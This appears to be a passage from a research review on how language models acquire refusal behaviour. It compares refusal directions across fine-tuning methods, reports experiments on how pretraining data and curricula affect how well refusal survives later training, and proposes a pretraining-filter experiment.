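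Agreement between the directions also depended on the model. In Gemma 2 9B, all three directions partly converged in layers 13 to 21, and the cosine between SFT and ORPO fell only from 0.80 to 0.72 in the later layers. In Qwen3 8B, only SFT and ORPO converged. Llama 3.1 8B had the least convergence of the three models. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, since directions computed from resampled prompts usually had cosines above 0.9.

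Some of the agreement between methods could come from the shared base model. If two fine-tuned directions have nothing in common except the base direction, the cosine between them is the product of their cosines with it. For the base direction alone to explain the cosine of 0.72 between Gemma's SFT and ORPO directions, each would need a cosine of about 0.85 with the base direction. If their cosines with it were lower, the two methods must have added something similar, which would be unsurprising because both learned from the same source of safety data.

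Two features of the experiment complicate the comparison. ORPO used 11,179 prompts while the other methods used 20,000, so the method was not the only difference. Also, a model that reasons before answering may decide whether to refuse during its reasoning. If the researchers measured the direction at the end of the prompt, as most studies do, they may have done so before the model decided.

### Why a low cosine does not rule out pretrained parts

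Du and colleagues also found a low cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B. Low similarity is evidence against the view that the refusal direction already exists after pretraining and post-training only strengthens it. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the refusal mechanism.

A base model could represent harm while it reads a request but not carry this information forward to the point where the reply begins. Activity along a direction *v* at that point could still lead its later layers to write an apology, as they might after an unanswerable question. In such a model, harmful and harmless requests would not differ along *v*, so the difference in means would point somewhere else. Fine-tuning could train a few attention heads to copy the harm signal forward and write it along *v*. The new refusal direction would be close to *v* and could be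 almost perpendicular to the base model's difference in means.

In this example, pretraining supplied the representation of harm, the layers that respond to *v* and the words of the apology, and fine-tuning added only the connection. Adding *v* to the base model would make it refuse, so backward transfer would succeed despite the low cosine. Ablating *v* would change little, because harmful requests produce hardly any activity along it in the base model. LLaMA 1 behaved roughly this way when Kissane and colleagues tested it with Vicuna's direction.

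### Changing the last part of pretraining

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested the effect of different pretraining data, which following a single model can't show. They made six branches from a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B taken after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. Each branch continued pretraining on 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the model had already seen, from a different source. The sources were general web text, a differently filtered web collection, writing about norms and AI policy, safety text, mathematics, and synthetic educational text. All six then received the same SFT, which included examples of refusal, followed by the same DPO.

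The DPO data rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety, so refusal fell as a side effect. The table compares the web and safety branches with a version that had no extra pretraining. Results are averaged over three sets of harmful requests and three random seeds.

| Extra pretraining text | Refusal after SFT | Refusal lost during DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 37.8 points |
| General web text | 89.5% | 32.2 points |
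| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 points |

After SFT, none of the other five branches differed significantly from the safety branch. This is a weak test with only three seeds, but the gap between the web and safety branches was only about one point, in the web branch's favor. After DPO, the safety branch refused significantly more than every branch except the one trained on synthetic educational text, so the protection is not unique to safety text.

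The protection also doesn't seem to come from practice at writing refusals. The safety text consisted largely of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. The text about norms contained more explicit refusal language but gave no consistent protection.

The order of the training text also mattered. Lu and colleagues gave two branches the same safety and web text in opposite orders. The branch trained on safety text last lost 34.8 points of refusal on one set of harmful requests, while the branch trained on it first lost 50.7. The main result also held for reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both branches learned the task equally well, but the web branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety branch lost 6.1. A replication with Pythia 1B gave a similar result for DPO.

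The effect shrank as the preceding pretraining grew longer. The same 500 million tokens preserved 9.1 points of refusal when they followed 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points after 504 billion, and about half a point after 4 trillion. Adding a small amount of such text at the end therefore makes little difference to a fully trained model. The experiment did not test 40 billion tokens of it, which would be 1% of a 4-trillion-token run.

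This experiment is direct evidence that pretraining affects how well refusal survives further training, because the researchers assigned the pretraining data and kept everything afterwards the same. But all six branches learned to refuse from the same SFT examples, and Lu and colleagues attribute the refusals to SFT. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better judgement of harm.

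The cause of the difference is unclear. In a check on one seed, DPO changed the weights of both the web and safety branches by about 0.17%. Projections on a refusal direction did not clearly separate the two branches. These results are compatible with both readings. The branches would suit a transfer experiment because they share most of their pretraining and probably most of their coordinates. If their refusal directions were interchangeable but their refusals still differed in durability, the influence of pretraining would have to lie mainly outside that direction.

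### Building refusal from existing circuits

In small artificial models, researchers can choose a refusal behaviour that pretraining could not have taught. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string. Each input contained four solved examples, from which the model had to infer which task to do.

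The two curricula differed only in the order of the training data. In the balanced curriculum, both tasks were equally common throughout. In the imbalanced one, copy-last tasks made up 90% of the inputs at first, then gradually fell to half. All 100 models trained on the imbalanced curriculum learned to solve new inputs, compared with 22 of the 100 trained on the balanced one.

The researchers then fine-tuned the successful models to answer one task with a special refusal token and keep doing the other. Models from the balanced curriculum often refused both tasks, especially early in fine-tuning, while models from the imbalanced curriculum rarely did.

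Tests on the models before fine-tuning suggest why. Bruijns and colleagues replaced the second attention layer's output with its average and measured accuracy on each task.

| Curriculum | Copy-first accuracy | Copy-last accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced | 2.1% | 99.1% |

In the balanced models both tasks depended on this layer, while in the imbalanced models copy-last could be performed without it. After fine-tuning, the researchers copied activations from inputs that the model refused into matching inputs for the other task. This caused refusals when the activations came from the components that had been most important for the original tasks. Those components were all in the attention layer in balanced models, but included the MLP layer in imbalanced models.

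The copying tasks did not use the refusal token, so pretraining did not teach these models to refuse. Refusal still depended on circuits from pretraining, and the pretraining curriculum affected how precisely the models refused. It would therefore be wrong to infer, from components used both before and after fine-tuning, that refusal in these models came from pretraining. The same inference about a language model needs independent evidence that the base model refuses.

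A second experiment used artificial sentences that followed or broke a set of rules, and its result was similar to Lu and colleagues'. After fine-tuning on correct sentences, models from both curricula rarely broke the rules when they wrote freely. But when a prompt directly triggered a rule, the balanced models gave more probability to answers that broke it. In both studies, similar behaviour after fine-tuning hid a difference that came from pretraining.

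Copying symbols is far simpler than judging requests, and a one-token refusal is much simpler than a written apology. Bruijns and colleagues also tested components rather than refusal directions. Their models would allow an easy test of backward transfer: adding the fine-tuned model's refusal direction to the pretrained model. The pretrained model was not trained to produce the refusal token, so the addition might well fail to produce it, but could still affect which task the model performs. That outcome would show that the two models share coordinates but not the ability to refuse.

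### Pretraining without refusals

In the equivalent experiment for language models, researchers would pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with refusals removed, then give both the same post-training. They could then test each fine-tuned model's refusal direction in its own base model, so they wouldn't need to match coordinates between separate pretraining runs.

The filter would need to remove more than refusals by AI assistants, because LLaMA 1 and Pythia refused some requests without having learned from ChatGPT, and people also decline requests in emails, fiction and online discussions. But a filter that removed every apology could leave the base model without the words to refuse, and adding the direction might then fail for that reason alone. The filter would therefore need to keep apologies for other things, such as being late. It would also need to keep harmful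 content, or the experiment would remove the representation of harm along with refusal.

Backward addition would give the main result:

| Ordinary base model | Base model without refusals in its data | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses more | Refuses about as much more | Transfer does not require refusals in pretraining |
| Refuses more | Changes little | Transfer depends on refusals in pretraining |
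| Changes little | Changes little | Something else prevents transfer, and the test is uninformative |

The first outcome would be strong evidence that inherited coordinates and general language ability are enough for backward addition to work. The second would support the pretrained-refusal reading, as long as the filtered model could still write a refusal when a story or dialogue clearly called for one.

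If the filter worked and the filtered model still refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones before any intervention, that would show that pretraining can produce refusals without examples to copy. Researchers could then ablate the fine-tuned model's refusal direction in the filtered model to see whether those refusals depend on it.

Lu and colleagues' method of branching from one checkpoint could make the comparison more precise. Researchers would pretrain a model on filtered text, split it into two branches near the end of pretraining, and add refusals to only one branch's data. Because the branches would have nearly the same coordinates, researchers could compare their directions without a rotation. If refusals in pretraining determine the later refusal direction, the branch trained on them should already have a similar direction before SFT, and the other branch should not.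 If post-training builds the direction largely by itself, both branches should have nearly the same direction after identical SFT.
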